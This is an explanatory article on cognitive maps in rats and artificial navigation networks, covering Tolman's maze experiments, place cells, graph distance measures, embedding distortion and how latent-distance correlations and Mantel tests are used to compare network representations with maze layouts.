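# Cognitive maps in neural navigation networks and how their match to the environment is measured

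## Cognitive maps and the networks that might contain them

A cognitive map is an internal representation of how places relate to one another that supports flexible navigation, such as taking a shortcut or finding a detour. Psychologists proposed the idea in the 1940s to explain how rats behave in mazes, and neuroscientists later looked for its basis in the brain. More recently, computer scientists have looked for cognitive maps in artificial neural networks. When a network learns to find paths through a maze or a building, its internal states sometimes end up arranged in a way that resembles the place, even though it was not explicitly trained to make a map. Researchers disagree about when such an arrangement counts as a map, and they measure it in several ways.

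The question matters for interpreting trained systems because good performance in familiar conditions is a poor predictor of performance in unfamiliar ones. An agent that plans over an internal map should cope when someone locks a door, unlike one that has memorised its routes. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, also hope that understanding such representations in small networks will help people steer the behaviour of larger ones.

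### Rats, shortcuts and place cells

In the first half of the twentieth century, the prevailing view of animal learning was behaviourism, which held that an animal learns by linking a stimulus to a response and that reward strengthens the link. The American psychologist Edward Tolman doubted this. In 1930 he and C. H. Honzik published an experiment, described in Ormrod (2008), *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, in which three groups of rats ran a difficult maze. One group found food at the end every time, another never did, and the third found food only from the eleventh day on.

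The late-fed rats caught up almost at once. Each rat ran the maze once a day, and according to a textbook summary, Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the late-fed rats did as well on day 12 as the rats that had eaten every day. Ormrod adds that they went on to make fewer wrong turns. If learning needed reward, the late-fed rats would have started learning only on day 11 and improved as slowly as the always-fed rats had in their first days. Instead, they had evidently learned a good deal about the maze during the ten days without food but had no reason to show it, so psychologists call this latent learning.

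The rats that never found food also improved a little. *Tell me why*, a 2024 paper on memory, attributes this to the small reward of getting out of the maze. "Without reward" is therefore not strictly accurate, but such a weak incentive can hardly explain the other rats' sudden improvement after a single meal.

Latent learning is evidence that the rats had learned something, but that could have been just a memorised string of turns. Evidence for a map has to come from a route the animal has never taken. To look for it, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 rats in 1946 to follow one winding runway to food, then blocked it and offered 18 other alleys. Ormrod explains that rats that had only learned a response should have chosen an alley next to the blocked one, because those were the most similar. Few did, and the most common choice was an alley that looked like a shortcut to the food. Two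 years later, in *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*, Tolman proposed that rats learn how the parts of an environment lie in relation to one another, and he called this knowledge a cognitive map.

A 2026 meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found that Tolman's shortcut result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for shortcutting in this maze. In the original experiment, a desk lamp behind the food was the only light in the room, so a rat could have done well just by heading for the lamp. Latent learning is better supported but is weaker evidence for cognitive maps. It has appeared in mazes of different designs, although *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) points out that its strength depends on what the animals do during the unrewarded period.

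John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel tried to define the concept precisely in a 1978 book, *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain, and damage to it impairs memory. In a summary of the book, O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) called Tolman's use of the idea "loose and ill-defined". In their account, a cognitive map is a set of place representations, linked by rules that stand for the distances and directions between them. The animal builds the map by exploring, and works out the distances and directions from its own movements. No single landmark is essential, because different sets of cues can identify the same place. An animal with such a map can head for a place it cannot perceive from where it is, and can get there "by any available route".

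They contrasted this with route strategies, which need no map. Some of these specify what to approach (one of their examples is "go to the light", which also fits Tolman's lamp well). Others specify a movement, such as a 90-degree right turn at the corner. Route strategies can work very well until something on the route changes. The definition is stricter than Tolman's because it specifies what a map must contain and what an animal with a map must be able to do. It also ties the map to a particular part of the brain, a condition that no artificial network could meet.

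The biological case for cognitive maps rested on place cells. In *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971) recorded from 76 units (roughly, single neurons) in and around the hippocampus of 23 rats. Eight units fired only or mostly when the rat was in one part of the platform and facing one way. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky proposed from these eight that the hippocampus holds a map, which lets the brain anticipate what the animal will sense after a given movement. Many neuroscientists were unimpressed at first. In *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*, an essay on the book of the same name, Kubie (2014) recalls that the effect was not shown convincingly until computerised recording arrived in the mid-1980s.

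Researchers later found grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, which feeds into the hippocampus. Hafting and colleagues found, in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (2005), that a grid cell fires at many places, which form a pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. Neighbouring grid cells have patterns with the same spacing and orientation. O'Keefe shared the 2014 Nobel Prize with May-Britt and Edvard Moser, whose laboratory discovered grid cells. Some artificial networks contain units that respond in similar ways.

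### Mazes as graphs, and four kinds of network

Comparing a network's internal states with a maze requires a precise description of the maze. This is usually an environment graph G = (V, E), where the nodes V are places and the edges E are the possible moves between them. An open grid of 10 by 10 cells has 100 nodes and 180 edges, one for each pair of cells that share a side. A wall between two cells removes the edge between them. The graph records only which moves are possible, so coordinates or corridor lengths must be added as labels.

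In the network, researchers study latent vectors. A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A latent vector is the list that a chosen layer produces for one place, one graph node or one moment. A list of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the distance between two such points can be measured, just as it can on paper. Researchers can therefore test whether places that are close in the maze also have latent vectors that are close. Whether a latent vector corresponds to a place, a graph node or a moment depends on the network, and four quite different kinds of network appear in this research.

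Manir and Oates (2025), in *Hierarchical Learning for Maze Navigation*, use a graph convolutional network (GCN) that receives the whole environment graph at once and never moves through it. Each node starts with a short list of features, including its coordinates, whether it is blocked and how many neighbours it has. A GCN layer mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours and applies learned weights. After one layer, a node's vector reflects its immediate surroundings, and each further layer extends the reach by one step. The network then labels every node as on or off the shortest path from one corner of the grid to the opposite corner. Each place has exactly one latent vector, which makes comparison with the maze easy. However, the input includes the coordinates, so some of the spatial order in the latent vectors may not come from learning.

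The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) travel through simulated copies of real houses without vision. They receive only the location of the goal and their own position and heading relative to where they started. At each step, an agent goes forward 25 centimetres, turns 10 degrees or stops. It earns reward for shortening the remaining path to the goal and for stopping within 20 centimetres of it. The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of trials in houses they had never been in. Each agent's network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. This memory, which consists of 3,072 numbers, is its latent vector. If the agent passes the same spot twice, the vector will generally be different each time because the agent's history has changed.

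Spies and colleagues train transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to solve mazes by predicting text. The text lists the maze's connections in random order, then gives the start and the target, and the network has to continue with the cells of the path. Their two best models solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. A transformer has a latent vector for every item in the text at every layer, and these vectors need not correspond to places. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) cites work by Nolte and colleagues in which the vector at a single item encoded the connections of the maze. In such a case the network encodes the layout but has no set of place vectors whose distances could be compared with it. The mazes in Spies and colleagues' experiments contain no loops, so only one path joins any two cells and there are no detours to find.

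The remaining kind of network has no goal to reach and learns to predict the next observation from a stream of observations and actions. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (2026) describes such a model for small grid-worlds. Its training data contain neither the agent's position nor the true graph, which are used only to score the result afterwards. The main difficulty is aliasing, where places look identical and can be told apart only by how the agent reached them. To distinguish them, the model keeps several hidden states, or clones, for each observation and learns which clone follows which. Its latent vector can be written as the probability, for each clone, that the agent is in that state. This set-up is the closest of the four to Tolman and Honzik's ten days without food.

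### Three claims in one phrase

People who write that a network "has a map" may mean any of three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that spatial information is present. A researcher can test this by fitting a decoder, a simple model that takes a latent vector and returns a position, to some of the vectors. If the decoder also gives the right positions for places or moments it was not fitted on, the information is present. A place cell is evidence of this kind, since an observer can infer something about where the rat is from the cell's firing.

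A stronger claim is that the internal geometry matches the layout of the environment, meaning that the further apart two places are, the further apart their latent vectors are. Latent vectors can contain position without having this geometry. For example, if two numbers in a 512-number latent vector held the position exactly and the other 510 varied widely for unrelated reasons, a decoder could read the position perfectly, but the distance between two vectors would depend almost entirely on the other 510.

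The direct test of whether the network uses the structure to navigate is to alter the relevant part of the latent vector and see whether the route changes to fit the altered map. The nearest equivalent in rats was damage to the hippocampus, after which the animals did badly in mazes. A matching geometry is not enough to show that the network uses it, because one layer may carry coordinates over from the input while later layers do not use them. A network could also navigate without a matching geometry, by planning a route from a stored list of connections, even if no two latent vectors were the right distance apart.

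Much of the disagreement over cognitive maps in animals comes from confusing these claims. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, found two main definitions. One counts any representation of space as a cognitive map, which is close to the presence claim. The other, from Tolman and from O'Keefe and Nadel, requires a memory of landmarks that makes new shortcuts possible. Bennett argued that no animal had been conclusively shown to have a map in the second sense, because simpler explanations always remained. For instance, the shortcut may not have been new, or the animal may have recognised a familiar landmark from a new angle. The literature on networks has the same ambiguity. Wijmans and colleagues use "map" for a spatial representation that supports behaviour such as shortcuts, and acknowledge that their results do not meet O'Keefe and Nadel's full definition. Spies and colleagues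 prefer the term "world model", which they require to preserve the structure of the environment and affect what the network does.

Successful navigation establishes none of the three claims. In a hypothetical building, nine rooms form a three-by-three square, with a door between every two neighbouring rooms. Each room has a name on the wall, and each of the twelve doors has a randomly chosen number painted on it. A delivery robot carries a table with 72 rows in shuffled order, one for every combination of current room and destination. Each row gives the number of the next door to open. The robot reads the name on the wall, finds the row, goes through the door and repeats. It always reaches its destination by a shortest route.

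The robot's internal state at any moment is a row number. The numbering is arbitrary, so a decoder fitted on sixty of the rows would do no better than chance on the other twelve. Rows for adjacent rooms may be 3 and 61, so the geometry does not match the layout. The robot also does not use any relation between rooms when it picks a door. Someone could reconstruct the floor plan by tracing through the whole table, but following the robot around would work equally well. If one door is locked, getting between the two rooms it joined takes three moves instead of one. A robot with a map could work that out, but this one goes to the locked door and stays there.

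Wijmans and colleagues produced something close to this robot with a real network. They trained each agent in a single house, using coordinates that stayed fixed across trials, and the agents learned the shortest paths through that house. Each agent succeeded in 100% of trials in its training house and 0% in a new one. Wijmans and colleagues describe this as memorising, and it may well be, but the 0% does not prove it, because an agent with an excellent map of one house would also fail in another. Distinguishing memorised paths from a map would require examining the agent's latent vectors or shutting a door in its training house.

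## Which distances describe an environment's layout

Shutting a door in a house leaves every room where it was but can make the walk between two rooms much longer. Whether the layout has changed depends on whether it is described by straight-line distance or walking distance. Whether a network's latent geometry matches the layout also depends on this choice.

### Straight lines, grid steps and routes

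The Euclidean distance between two cells of a grid maze, one in column x₁ and row y₁ and the other in column x₂ and row y₂, is the length of the straight line between them, √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²). Their Manhattan distance is the number of columns plus the number of rows separating them, |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|. Both ignore walls. Path distance, also called geodesic distance, is the length of the shortest route someone could take through the maze. Opposite corners of an open 10-by-10 grid are about 12.7 apart in a straight line and 18 apart by the other two measures.

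Manhattan and path distance always agree in an open grid where moves go up, down, left and right. If a wall stands between two neighbouring cells, the Manhattan distance stays at 1, but the path distance rises to at least 3. In a 10-by-10 maze that is one winding corridor, the path distance between two neighbouring cells can be as much as 99. Latent vectors could therefore reproduce every Euclidean or Manhattan distance in a maze perfectly and still contain no information about its walls.

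Manir and Oates say in their main text that they compare latent distances with Euclidean distances in the maze, but in their appendix they say they use Manhattan distances. On the open grid where they first trained their network, Manhattan distance equals path distance. They then removed edges to make new test mazes, which changes the path distances but not the Euclidean or Manhattan distances.

### Same connections, same order, same scale

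Papers often describe a network's internal states as "mirroring" a maze or being "isomorphic" to it. In mathematics, two graphs are isomorphic if their nodes can be paired off so that two nodes share an edge in one graph exactly when their partners share an edge in the other, so only the connections matter. Testing for isomorphism requires extracting a graph from the network, which is fairly easy with a clone-structured model because it learns explicit transitions between hidden states. In *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs*, the learned graph contained every true connection in every environment, a recall of 1.00. Isomorphism also requires that the graph contain no false connections, which recall does not measure.

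The other two meanings concern distances. A latent space preserves order if, whenever places A and B are closer together than C and D, the same is true of their latent vectors. It is isometric if every latent distance equals the true distance. *Finite Metric Spaces*, Linial's survey of how sets of distances fit into geometric spaces, also allows an isometry to multiply all distances by the same constant, which suits latent spaces because their units are arbitrary.

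With path distance, isometry guarantees that the distances between places are in the right order, which in turn guarantees the right connections. Neighbours are the pairs at the shortest path distance, so some cut-off on latent distance will pick them out. With Euclidean distance, the right order does not guarantee the right connections. A floor plan drawn to scale but without walls or doors preserves every straight-line distance, yet it can't be used to find a route because it doesn't show which places are connected.

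Manir and Oates use "isomorphic" to mean that latent distances correlate highly with maze distances. They take a high Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, as a sign that the maze's topology is preserved. They take a high Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line, as a sign that the ratios of distances are preserved too. These criteria are loose versions of order preservation and isometry. Because their maze distances ignore walls, even a perfect Spearman correlation would not establish which cells are connected. A perfect Pearson correlation would not establish that ratios are preserved, because adding the same constant to every latent distance changes the ratios but not the correlation.

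### Why four cells do not fit

Isometry with path distance is usually impossible in a Euclidean latent space, however well the network has learned. To prove this with four cells, let A, B, C and D be the cells, in order, around a two-by-two square with no walls. Neighbours are 1 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart. Suppose four latent vectors had exactly these distances.

1. The distance from A to C is 2, and going from A to B to C also covers 1 + 1 = 2. In Euclidean space a detour through a third point is always longer unless that point lies on the straight line, so B lies on the line from A to C, at its midpoint.
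2. The same argument applies to D, which must also be at the midpoint.
3. B and D are then the same point, at distance 0. They should be 2 apart.

Adding dimensions does not help, because the argument holds for any number of them. Multiplying all the distances by a constant does not help either.

The best compromise is an ordinary square, whose sides have the correct length but whose diagonals are 1.41 instead of 2. Linial measures this mismatch by its distortion, which is the largest ratio of latent to true distance divided by the smallest such ratio. An isometry has a distortion of 1, and the square has a distortion of √2, or about 1.41. Per Enflo proved in 1969 that no arrangement has a lower distortion.

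Mazes without loops have the same problem wherever three corridors meet. Linial considers a junction with three places around it, each 1 from the junction and 2 from one another. To preserve these distances exactly, the junction would have to be the midpoint between every two of the places, which would force two of them to coincide. Spreading the corridors 120 degrees apart gives the lowest possible distortion, about 1.15.

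Nowak, Ortiz Marrero and Young (2018) showed in *On the Structure of Isometrically Embeddable Metric Spaces* that, for any graph whose edges all have the same length, the path distances fit exactly only if the graph is a single unbranched path or every node is joined to every other. No three cells of a square grid are all neighbours of one another, so the only grid mazes that meet this condition are single corridors.

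Their proof uses a test due to Isaac Schoenberg. Each place gets a weight, and the weights add up to zero. The test sums, over every pair of places, the product of their two weights and the squared distance between them. For points in Euclidean space, this sum is never positive. If the weights around the two-by-two square are +1, −1, +1 and −1, each of the two diagonals contributes 4 and each of the four sides contributes −1. The sum is 4, so no points in Euclidean space have these distances.

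The misfit doesn't have to be large. According to Linial's survey, the smallest possible distortion for n places grows at most in proportion to log n. For graphs that can be drawn on a flat surface without edges crossing, which include all grid mazes, the bound is proportional to √(log n). For graphs without loops, such as the mazes in Spies and colleagues' experiments, it is proportional to √(log log n), which hardly grows as n increases.

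The impossibility also depends on measuring latent distance along straight lines in flat space. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) shows that graphs fit on suitably curved surfaces with a distortion as close to 1 as desired. Even in flat space, the squared latent distance can match Manhattan distance exactly on an open grid. In a 10-by-10 grid with columns numbered 0 to 9, each column number can be coded as that many ones followed by zeros, so that column 3 becomes 111000000. Each cell's vector joins its column code to a row code built the same way, giving 18 numbers. The codes for columns 3 and 7 differ in four entries, and each differing entry adds 1 to the squared Euclidean distance, so the squared distance between two cells' vectors equals their Manhattan distance.

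With this unary code, the ordinary latent distance is the square root of the Manhattan distance. Opposite corners of the grid are about 4.2 apart in latent space instead of 18, while neighbours are still 1 apart. The distortion is therefore 4.2, even though the Spearman correlation is 1 because the order of the distances is preserved.

A similar code works for any maze without loops. It has one entry for each passage between two cells, and a cell's vector has a 1 for every passage on the route from the entrance to that cell and a 0 for every other passage. Two cells' vectors then differ in exactly the entries for the passages on the route between them, so the squared latent distance equals the path distance. Some mazes with loops have no code of this kind.

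### Distances from random walks

An agent that learns by moving around is not told any distances, but it can learn which places tend to follow which. This suggests another definition of closeness: y is close to x if an agent at x is likely to be at y soon. Peter Dayan's successor representation, from 1993, is an early version of the idea. For each pair of places it gives the expected number of future visits to y by an agent now at x, with later visits counting for less:

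M(x, y) = Σₜ γᵗ Pᵗ(x, y), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here Pᵗ(x, y) is the probability of being at y after t steps when starting from x, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight given to later visits shrinks. The result depends on how the agent usually moves as well as on the building. If the agent never turns left at a certain junction, the rooms on the left count as far away even if they are next door.

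The successor representation adds all time scales together. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration*, keep them separate. Their main experiments use two simulated mazes called Large and Giant. In each, an agent took four million random steps on a grid, moving to one of the eight neighbouring positions or staying put. A network then received pairs of observations along with a horizon τ, meaning a number of steps. It learned to distinguish real pairs, which were τ steps apart in the walk, from pairs whose second observation came from a random point in the data. It learned this without any actions, rewards or distances. Its score for a pair approximates

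G*(x, y, τ) = log [ p(y | x, τ) / p₀(y) ],

where p(y | x, τ) is the probability of being at y τ steps after x, and p₀(y) is how common y is overall. A high score means that starting from x makes y much more likely than usual.

Kong and colleagues prove two propositions about the ideal score. One concerns short horizons, in the limit where the steps become so small that the walk turns into continuous diffusion:

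−4ατ · G*(x, y, τ) → d(x, y)² as τ → 0,

where d is path distance and α is a constant for how fast the walk spreads. In words, the score at very short times depends on the square of the path distance, so places with shorter routes to the goal score higher. A spot just behind a wall gets a lower score than one that is further away in a straight line but easier to reach. The limit does not carry over directly to a fixed grid. After a single step the agent can only be at a neighbouring position or where it started, so the ideal score at horizon 1 treats a place two steps away and a place fifty steps away alike.

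The other proposition concerns longer horizons and holds on a fixed grid:

G*(x, y, τ) = log [ 1 + Σⱼ λⱼ^τ ψⱼ(x) ψⱼ(y) ], summed over j = 2, 3, …

Each ψⱼ is a pattern that assigns a number to every place, and its strength is multiplied by λⱼ, a number between −1 and 1, at every step. Patterns with λⱼ close to 1 last longest, and they distinguish regions with little traffic between them. For example, suppose an agent spends half its time in each of two rooms and goes through the doorway from left to right on one step in 1,000. Kong and colleagues' bound then gives λ₂ ≥ 0.996. A pattern with λ = 0.996 keeps 67% of its strength after 100 steps, while one with λ = 0.9, which might distinguish the corners of one room, keeps about 0.003%. At this horizon, the score still reflects which room the agent started in but hardly reflects where in that room it started. At much longer horizons, even the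 difference between the rooms disappears, and every pair scores close to zero.

To see whether the trained network followed this pattern, Kong and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between latent distance and path distance in the Large maze, separately for near pairs (at most eight steps apart) and far pairs.

| Horizon (steps) | 1 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near pairs | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
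| Far pairs | −0.01 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.70 |

At horizon 1, the latent distances order near pairs almost perfectly but contain no information about the order of far pairs. At horizon 256, they order far pairs very well but blur the order of near ones. By horizon 4,096, the order of far pairs has worsened too, as expected once the walk's position starts to become independent of its starting point. The same network, with the same weights, produces a different latent vector for the same place at each horizon. How well its latent geometry matches the maze therefore depends on the horizon and on whether near or far pairs are compared.

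The 0.95 is a little surprising, because the ideal score at horizon 1 contains no information about the order of pairs between two and eight steps apart. Chaining probably explains much of it, because if training brings each place's vector close to those of its neighbours, the vectors of places two or three steps apart cannot end up very far from each other. The network in this test also received positions as input, and some of their order may have carried over.

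To navigate with these scores, the agent uses a separate model to predict where each possible move would lead, then takes the move that most increases the estimated probability of reaching the goal at any horizon. Very short and very long horizons are of little use for a distant goal. A walk of a few steps almost never reaches it, whichever move comes first, and a very long walk is equally likely to end there whatever the first move was. In open space, the most informative horizon grows with the square of the distance to the goal, so a goal twice as far away needs a horizon four times as long. The agent generally shortened its horizon as it approached the goal, although it wasn't programmed to do so.

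Given random start and goal positions, this agent succeeded in 97% of trials in Large and 85% in Giant. The best of five competing methods trained on random data reached 47% and 30%, though with a quarter as many steps to learn from. Cutting the agent's walk to that length lowered its success on the benchmark's own tasks only from 92% to 91% in Large, but from 76% to 49% in Giant. Long horizons also mattered more in Giant, where most of the improvement came as the longest horizon available to the agent rose from 256 to about 1,024. In Large, success was already about 80% with horizons only up to 64.

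Kong and colleagues designed the agent to navigate by these scores, so its success does not show whether networks learn to use such structure on their own. It does show that an agent can plan with distances learned from aimless wandering, at least where it has wandered. When the walk covered only a quarter of Large, success on the benchmark's tasks fell to 9%. Each model also works only in the environment where it was trained.

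### Euclidean and path distance in the hippocampus

Neuroscientists have asked whether the hippocampus represents straight-line or path distance, which is hard to determine mainly because the two are usually correlated. Niederhauser, Lester and colleagues (2022), in *Testing geometric representation hypotheses from simulated place cell recordings*, tested a way to separate them using simulated data. They used 25 maze shapes with the same graph, in which a home tile leads to a central tile and from there to three goals, but the physical position of each goal can differ between shapes. They simulated 100 place cells that fired according to either physical position or position in the graph, and used a network to compress the activity to three numbers. Distances between the compressed vectors correlated better with whichever kind of distance had generated the data. Principal component analysis,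 a standard linear method, did not separate the two clearly, so a failure to find one geometry in real recordings may be due to the method.

In people, *The Hippocampus and Entorhinal Cortex Encode the Path and Euclidean Distances* reports that activity in the back of the hippocampus rose with the path distance to the goal during travel. Activity at the front rose with the Euclidean distance, though it was not specific to that distance. These results concern the distance from a traveller to a goal, whereas a latent-distance correlation is more like a comparison of brain activity for many pairs of places. Ottink, de Haas and Doeller (2025) made such a comparison in *Integration of Euclidean and path distances in hippocampal maps*.

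Ottink and colleagues had 32 participants learn the positions of eight objects in a virtual city, where three roadblocks forced detours. The roadblocks lowered the correlation between Euclidean and path distance to 0.57, compared with 0.9 in an earlier study. The researchers scanned participants' brains as they looked at pictures of the objects before and after learning, and measured how much more similar the activity patterns for each pair of objects had become. If the hippocampus holds a map, its patterns for objects that are close together in the city should have become more similar.

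The participants had clearly learned both distances. Their estimates of path distance correlated at 0.83 with the true values and their estimates of Euclidean distance at 0.79, and each set matched its own distance better than the other. The brain data are less clear. Ottink and colleagues scored each distance as 1 (short) or 2 (long) and predicted the change in similarity from the two scores and their product. In the left hippocampus, the product had the expected effect (p = 0.048), with similarity increasing most for pairs that were close by both measures, and they conclude that the hippocampus integrates the two distances. But the separate effect of Euclidean distance, also at p = 0.048, was opposite to the expected direction, as if distant objects had become more alike. Path distance showed a similar trend. The right hippocampus showed no effect across the whole group.

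The effects in the wrong direction may mean less than they seem to, because in a model that includes the product of the two distances, the coefficient for Euclidean distance describes pairs whose path score is zero, and no pair had that score. The evidence for integration is also weak. Only seven of the 28 pairs were long by one measure and short by the other, which made the two distances hard to separate. Path distance also correlated at 0.99 with travel time, so travel time could have produced the same result. *Cognitive mapping*, a 2017 thesis with a similar design, found evidence of path distance in a frontal region and of neither distance in the hippocampus.

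Ottink and colleagues then moved two of the roadblocks, which changed many path distances but no Euclidean ones. Participants took the shortest route in 74% of trials, but across the whole group, hippocampal similarity did not follow the new path distances. It did so only in the 15 participants who, according to a separate test, relied more on remembered turns than on landmarks (p = 0.048).

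## Correlating latent distances with environment distances

Ottink and colleagues compared brain activity for pairs of objects using a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA). Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced the method in *Representational similarity analysis* because neuroscientists wanted to compare brains with computational models but could not say which unit of a model corresponds to which point in a brain scan. RSA avoids this problem by comparing distances. A researcher presents the same items to both systems, measures how different each system's responses are for every pair of items, and correlates the two sets of differences.

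The latent-distance correlation is a form of RSA that compares a network with an environment instead of with another system. The researcher correlates the distances between the latent vectors for different places with the distances between the places themselves. This is the most direct test of whether the network's internal geometry matches the environment's layout. Manir and Oates report a correlation of 0.90 for their maze network.

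### From latent vectors to one number

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a layer. Manir and Oates use the first layer of their GCN, after the step that sets negative values to zero.
2. Collect one latent vector for each place. For a recurrent agent, whose vector differs from visit to visit, the researcher must either average over visits or treat each moment as a separate item.
3. Calculate the distance between every two latent vectors, and between every two places. With n places, this gives two tables of n rows and n columns.
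4. Keep only the part of each table above the diagonal. The diagonal contains zeros, and the part below it repeats the part above.
5. Correlate the two lists of numbers that remain.

If dᵢⱼ is the latent distance between places i and j, eᵢⱼ is their distance in the environment, and d̄ and ē are the averages, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)(eᵢⱼ − ē) / √[ Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̄)² · Σ (eᵢⱼ − ē)² ], summed over all pairs with i < j.

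The Spearman correlation uses the same formula after replacing each distance with its rank, and tied distances share their average rank.

Rotating, shifting or uniformly stretching the latent space changes neither correlation, so the researcher doesn't need to know which latent dimensions encode position. But the score depends only on the latent vectors. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves this for RSA in general and concludes that two networks can have a perfect similarity score and still differ in other ways. A latent-distance correlation therefore cannot show whether later layers use the geometry it measures.

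### Six cells by hand

A small maze has two rows of three cells, with a wall between the rows except at the right-hand end. Cells 1, 2 and 3 run from left to right along the top, cell 4 is below cell 3, and cells 5 and 6 run back to the left. Cells 1 and 6 are on opposite sides of the wall, one cell width apart in a straight line but five moves apart along the corridor. The 15 pairs of cells fall into seven groups, each with a different combination of straight-line distance and number of moves.

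| Pairs | Path distance | Euclidean distance | Path rank | Euclidean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2–4, 3–5 | 2 | 1.41 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 1–3, 4–6 | 2 | 2 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 2–5 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 1–4, 3–6 | 3 | 2.24 | 11 | 14.5 |
| 1–5, 2–6 | 4 | 1.41 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| 1–6 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 4 |

The average path distance is 2.33 and the average Euclidean distance is 1.41. The products of each pair's two deviations from these averages add up to 2.09. The squared deviations add up to 23.33 for path distance and 3.24 for Euclidean distance, so the Pearson correlation is 2.09 / √(23.33 × 3.24) = 0.24. The same calculation on the ranks gives a Spearman correlation of 109.5 / √(262.5 × 246) = 0.43.

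Suppose a network's latent vector for each cell is a single number, the count of moves from cell 1. This is a perfect route map, and its latent distances have a correlation of 1 with path distance. Their correlation with Euclidean distance is only 0.24 or 0.43, so a researcher who used that distance might conclude that the network had no map. If a network instead stores each cell's coordinates and nothing about the wall, the correlation is 1 with Euclidean distance and 0.24 or 0.43 with path distance.

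The choice of pairs matters too. Leaving out the single pair 1–6 raises the Pearson correlation between the two distances from 0.24 to 0.47.

### Why 4,950 pairs are not 4,950 observations

With n places there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a 10-by-10 grid has 4,950. The latent distances for these pairs are not independent, because they all come from the same 100 latent vectors, and changing one vector changes 99 of the distances. The usual formula for the p-value assumes independence, so it produces values that are far too small for weak correlations, such as about 0.0004 for a correlation of 0.05.

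The standard remedy is the Mantel test, which dates from 1967 and is described in *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011). The researcher reassigns the latent vectors to cells at random, recalculates the distances and the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real arrangement. Because each shuffle moves whole places rather than individual distances, the entries in every shuffled table have the same dependence as those in the original.

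Six cells have only 720 possible orders. The perfect route map scores 1 in both the original order and its reverse, so its p-value is 2/720, or about 0.003, which is the lowest any map of this corridor can reach.

A low p-value rules out only the possibility that the network assigned its latent vectors to places at random. Almost any quantity that changes gradually across a maze will pass the test, including one unrelated to navigation. The test can also give false positives when both quantities it compares vary smoothly in space. Guillot and Rousset simulated pairs of unrelated quantities that each varied gradually across an area, and applied the test at the 5% level. For the smoothest quantities, the result was significant in 25% to 40% of cases with 50 sites, and in up to 55% with 200.

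Quilodrán, Currat and Montoya-Burgos (2023), in *Benchmarking the Mantel test and derived methods for testing association*, found no such excess when only one of the two varied smoothly. Researchers can therefore legitimately use the test to ask whether latent vectors vary with position at all. It becomes unreliable when they compare latent distances with another property of the places, such as each room's brightness, or compare two networks that have both learned something about position.

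A weak correlation between latent distances and environment distances may reflect a much stronger relation between individual latent values and position. Quilodrán and colleagues took two quantities that correlated at 0.5 across 50 objects and converted both to distances. The distances correlated at only 0.16 on average. When the original correlation was −0.5, the distances correlated at +0.15, because a distance does not record which of two values is larger.

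### Separating path distance from Euclidean distance

Because path and Euclidean distance are usually correlated, latent distances that match one will match the other to some extent. Partial correlation estimates how well latent distance (L) matches path distance (P) once Euclidean distance (E) has been taken into account:

r(L, P | E) = [ r(L, P) − r(L, E) · r(P, E) ] / √[ (1 − r(L, E)²)(1 − r(P, E)²) ].

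Suppose path distance and Euclidean distance in the environment correlate at 0.90, and latent distance correlates at 0.85 with path distance and 0.90 with Euclidean distance. The partial correlation between latent and path distance, controlling for Euclidean distance, is only 0.21, so Euclidean distance accounts for most of their apparent match. The partial correlation between latent and Euclidean distance, controlling for path distance, is 0.59.

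Ecologists face nearly the same problem when they ask whether genetic differences between populations follow the difficulty of travelling between them rather than the distance on a map, and they use the same formula. They usually test the result by shuffling, as in the Mantel test. Guillot and Rousset found that this partial Mantel test produces almost as many false positives as the simple one when both quantities vary smoothly. The formula also assumes linear relations. If the relation between latent and Euclidean distance is curved, some of that curvature can appear as a spurious correlation with path distance.

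It is safer to choose pairs for which the two distances disagree. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated walking robot in a U-shaped maze. The robot's critic is a network that represents the robot's current state and action as one latent vector and the goal as another. It uses the distance between them to estimate how easily the robot can reach the goal. Some critics measured that distance in flat space and others in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which large distances behave like distances along the branches of a tree.

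Over 20,000 pairs of positions and goals, latent distances in the hyperbolic critics had a higher Spearman correlation with path distance than those in the flat critics. Klein and colleagues note that a critic that follows only straight-line distance would also score highly. They therefore picked pairs of goals at similar straight-line distances whose path distances differed by at least 10 units, and counted how often the critic placed the goal with the longer route further away. Guessing would score 50%, and ranking by straight-line distance would score about the same. The hyperbolic critics were right more often than the flat ones, so their advantage did not come from straight-line distance. But training pushes these critics to make latent distance reflect how reachable a goal is, so the result doesn't show that this geometry emerges without such an objective.

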